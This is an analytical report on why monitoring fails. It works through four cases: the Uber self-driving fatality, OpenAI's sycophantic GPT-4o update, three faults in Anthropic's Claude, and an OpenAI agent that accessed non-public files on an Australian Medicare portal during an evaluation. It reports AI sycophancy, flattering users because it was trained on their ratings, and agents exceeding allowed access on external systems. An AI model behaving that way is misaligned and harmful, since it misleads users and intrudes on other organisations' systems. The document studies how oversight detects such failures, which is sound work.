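Surveys and focus groups depend on what practitioners remember, but after a serious failure, investigators can use records to establish which signals existed, when they appeared and who saw them. Monitoring can fail at four points: no signal exists, nobody looks at the signal, someone sees it but misreads it, or the person who understands it has no authority to act.

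### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. The operator behind the wheel was a human on the loop, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds:

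| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
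| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had built in the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause began without an alert, so the operator had 0.2 seconds of warning. Even an alert at the start of the pause would probably have come too late to stop the car, which needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking. The design therefore relied on the operator to notice the woman without help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and react.

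The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully the more rarely it fails. This resembles the loss of attention in experiments where people keep watch for long periods, although streaming a show is also a deliberate choice.

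The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision-warning system that could have given the driver a better warning, but Uber deactivated it during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. It would then have braked by itself and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

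Uber also had videos of its operators from cameras in the test cars, but supervisors rarely watched them, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks still caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones, which suggests that regular checks would have caught more. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a video of the operator involved in the crash before it happened. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

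When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car again carried two people. New software tracked the driver's gaze, sounded a chime after several seconds of looking away, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's system on, removed the one-second pause, and set up a separate safety department. The gaze software most directly addressed the weakness in the old arrangement, because supervisors received specific alerts and no longer had to choose which of many hours of video to watch.

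The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The finding about oversight is more useful for designing other systems, because Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the release.

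Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the update, asked experienced staff to try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided the good results outweighed the testers' unease.

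The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often users give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update had also added those ratings as a reward signal in training, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had been trained to achieve. If users enjoy flattery, adding more users to such a test makes the result more precise without making the test better at detecting sycophancy.

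OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it knew the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints from users. The detection delay was about three days from the start of the release.

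OpenAI has since committed to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when nobody can measure them exactly and the A/B test looks good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

It is harder to say whether the testers' unease alone should have stopped this release, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If that happens with half of all updates, their unease has low alert precision, and blocking every such release would hold back many good ones. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts about each update and comparing them with what happens after release.

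### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's model Claude gave some users worse answers because of three separate faults in the software and servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 September |
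| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software shortcut sometimes lost the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Worse answers | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

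A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect from average ratings. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 5% of answers, but to 15% of answers to misrouted requests. The overall thumbs-down rate would rise only from 5% to 5.08%. Anthropic would need almost 670,000 ratings before this rise was three times the sampling error, even if nothing else changed how users felt. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the rate would be 6.6%, and about 1,700 ratings would be enough.

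Some users fared much worse than average because once the system had sent one of their requests to the wrong server, it was likely to send their follow-up requests there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A monitor that compared ratings across server types, instead of averaging them all together, would probably have found the fault sooner.

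The lost-word fault went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that the software that picks Claude's next word occasionally dropped the most likely candidate. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time, depending on such things as whether debugging tools were switched on.

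Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began, the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic opened an investigation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the rise with that day's change to the servers. Engineers in the focus groups had the same difficulty.

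Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The complaints also looked random because each of three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules slowed the investigation further because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025).

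Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from faulty ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. This last change matters most for the routing fault, because a model can pass every test before release and still give bad answers if the live system sends requests to the wrong servers.

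### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

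The agent was not in production, but accounts differ on whether it was being trained or tested. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the run both a training exercise and an evaluation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's models had accessed government websites during "internal training and evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the breaches happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. The agent was therefore most likely being tested, although it was working on real websites. An unreleased model has no customers who might complain, as users of ChatGPT and Claude did.

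Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

- Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team documented the incident, which it had done by 12 August.
- At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.
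- Another nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

OpenAI had records of the run from the start, but no monitor had produced an alert that anyone acted on. Its staff found the incident while searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. They began that search after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), that attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By contrast, the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, Cyprus Mail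 reports.

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for the public to report security problems. Staff at Services Australia first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff. Much of the criticism was about the choice of inbox, but that added only a day and a half to the delay, whereas OpenAI had waited four weeks or more before writing.

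OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in unintended ways. (The monitor for sequences of actions that OpenAI described in July covered a model its staff were using.) The company has also promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said that these changes had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another case within 48 hours. One quick warning is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents the alarm misses.

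### Four points of failure

Most of these cases broke down at more than one point. The table puts each one where a change would probably have helped most, which is partly a matter of judgement:

| Point of failure | Case | Signal and who had it | Detection delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Medicare portal | No alert, only unexamined records at OpenAI | Up to 54 days at OpenAI, 84 at Services Australia | Real-time alarm during tests |
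| A signal nobody saw | Uber crash | Videos of operators, which supervisors rarely watched | Unknown for the phone use, which came to light after the crash | Software that alerts a supervisor |
| A signal misread | Faults in Claude | Users' complaints, which Anthropic's staff took for normal variation | About three weeks until the investigation | More sensitive evaluations, run continuously |
| A signal without authority to act | GPT-4o update | Unease among expert testers, who could not block the release | About three days after release began | Behaviour problems can block a release |

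The GPT-4o case also involved a misread signal, because OpenAI took users' approval as evidence that the model was behaving well. In the Uber case, the operator had no useful signal from the car either. The Medicare email was a signal, but for a short time nobody saw it.

The remedy depends on where the failure happened. Uber's cameras had already recorded operators using their phones, so the company needed someone to watch the footage, not a more accurate monitor. More reviewers would not have helped OpenAI in June, because no alert had identified which of the billions of runs to read. A sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but only if a bad result could block the release.

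None of the companies reported that an automated alert revealed the failure. User complaints led Anthropic to investigate, user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and a retrospective search uncovered the Medicare breach. This doesn't mean that automated monitors rarely work, because failures that a monitor catches within minutes are seldom described in published reports.

### What incident reports leave out

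Companies and investigators choose which failures to write about, and they mostly choose serious or well-known ones. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators may have been looking at their phones on many of those trips, but trips that end without harm do not lead to federal investigations. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail and made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

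This selection makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate. Suppose a company's monitors catch 95 of 100 failures early, and the company publishes a report on one of the other five. Readers would see one monitoring failure, just as they would if the monitors had caught only five. To tell the difference, they would need to know about the failures caught early, which companies rarely publish.

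OpenAI and Anthropic also have interests of their own when they report on their systems' failures. Outsiders can't check their accounts the way the NTSB, which is independent of Uber, could compare people's statements with the data. The operator in the Uber crash said that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the video, the tablet's data and the streaming records contradicted her. OpenAI and Anthropic admit embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more credible, but they also decide which details to include.

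Anthropic first told users that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, in a notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Its full report about a week later put the share at 16% in the worst hour. Both statements can be true, since the share was much lower for most of the month, but a customer who read only the notice could easily have underestimated the problem.

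Hindsight also makes early signs of failure look clearer than they were. Before everyone knew that GPT-4o was sycophantic, a tester's remark that it felt slightly off was one vague doubt among many good results. The same applies to the first complaints about Claude, and Anthropic does not report how often users complain when nothing is wrong.

Mandatory reporting would leave companies less choice about what to disclose, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support it. This could help with the weak incentives to report that practitioners described in the NIST workshops, but a company can report only the failures it has noticed. According to KBC, Anthropic said at the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That is reassuring only if the review would have recognised such a breach,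 which Anthropic could test with planted examples.
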